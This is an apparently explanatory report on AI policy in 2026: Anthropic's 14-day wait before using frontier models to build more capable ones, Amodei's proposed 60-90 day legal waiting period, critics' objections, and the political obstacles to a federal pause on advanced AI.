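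Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. In November, Amodei proposed a law requiring all the leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation of AI helped to build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most six such steps a year, however fast the systems worked. That would restrain a software-only singularity, which a ceiling on training compute might not. But companies could continue the research with older models, and Anthropic exempts safety work, so Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides where safety research ends and capabilities research begins.

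David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The charge applies more to the mandatory audits than to the waiting period, because a wait after each advance mainly slows whichever developer is ahead.

Trump has refused to slow AI. VOA reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said "we have to watch it". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so while Trump is in office a binding federal limit would need either his agreement or more than the 60 senators Leicht thinks a pause can't get.
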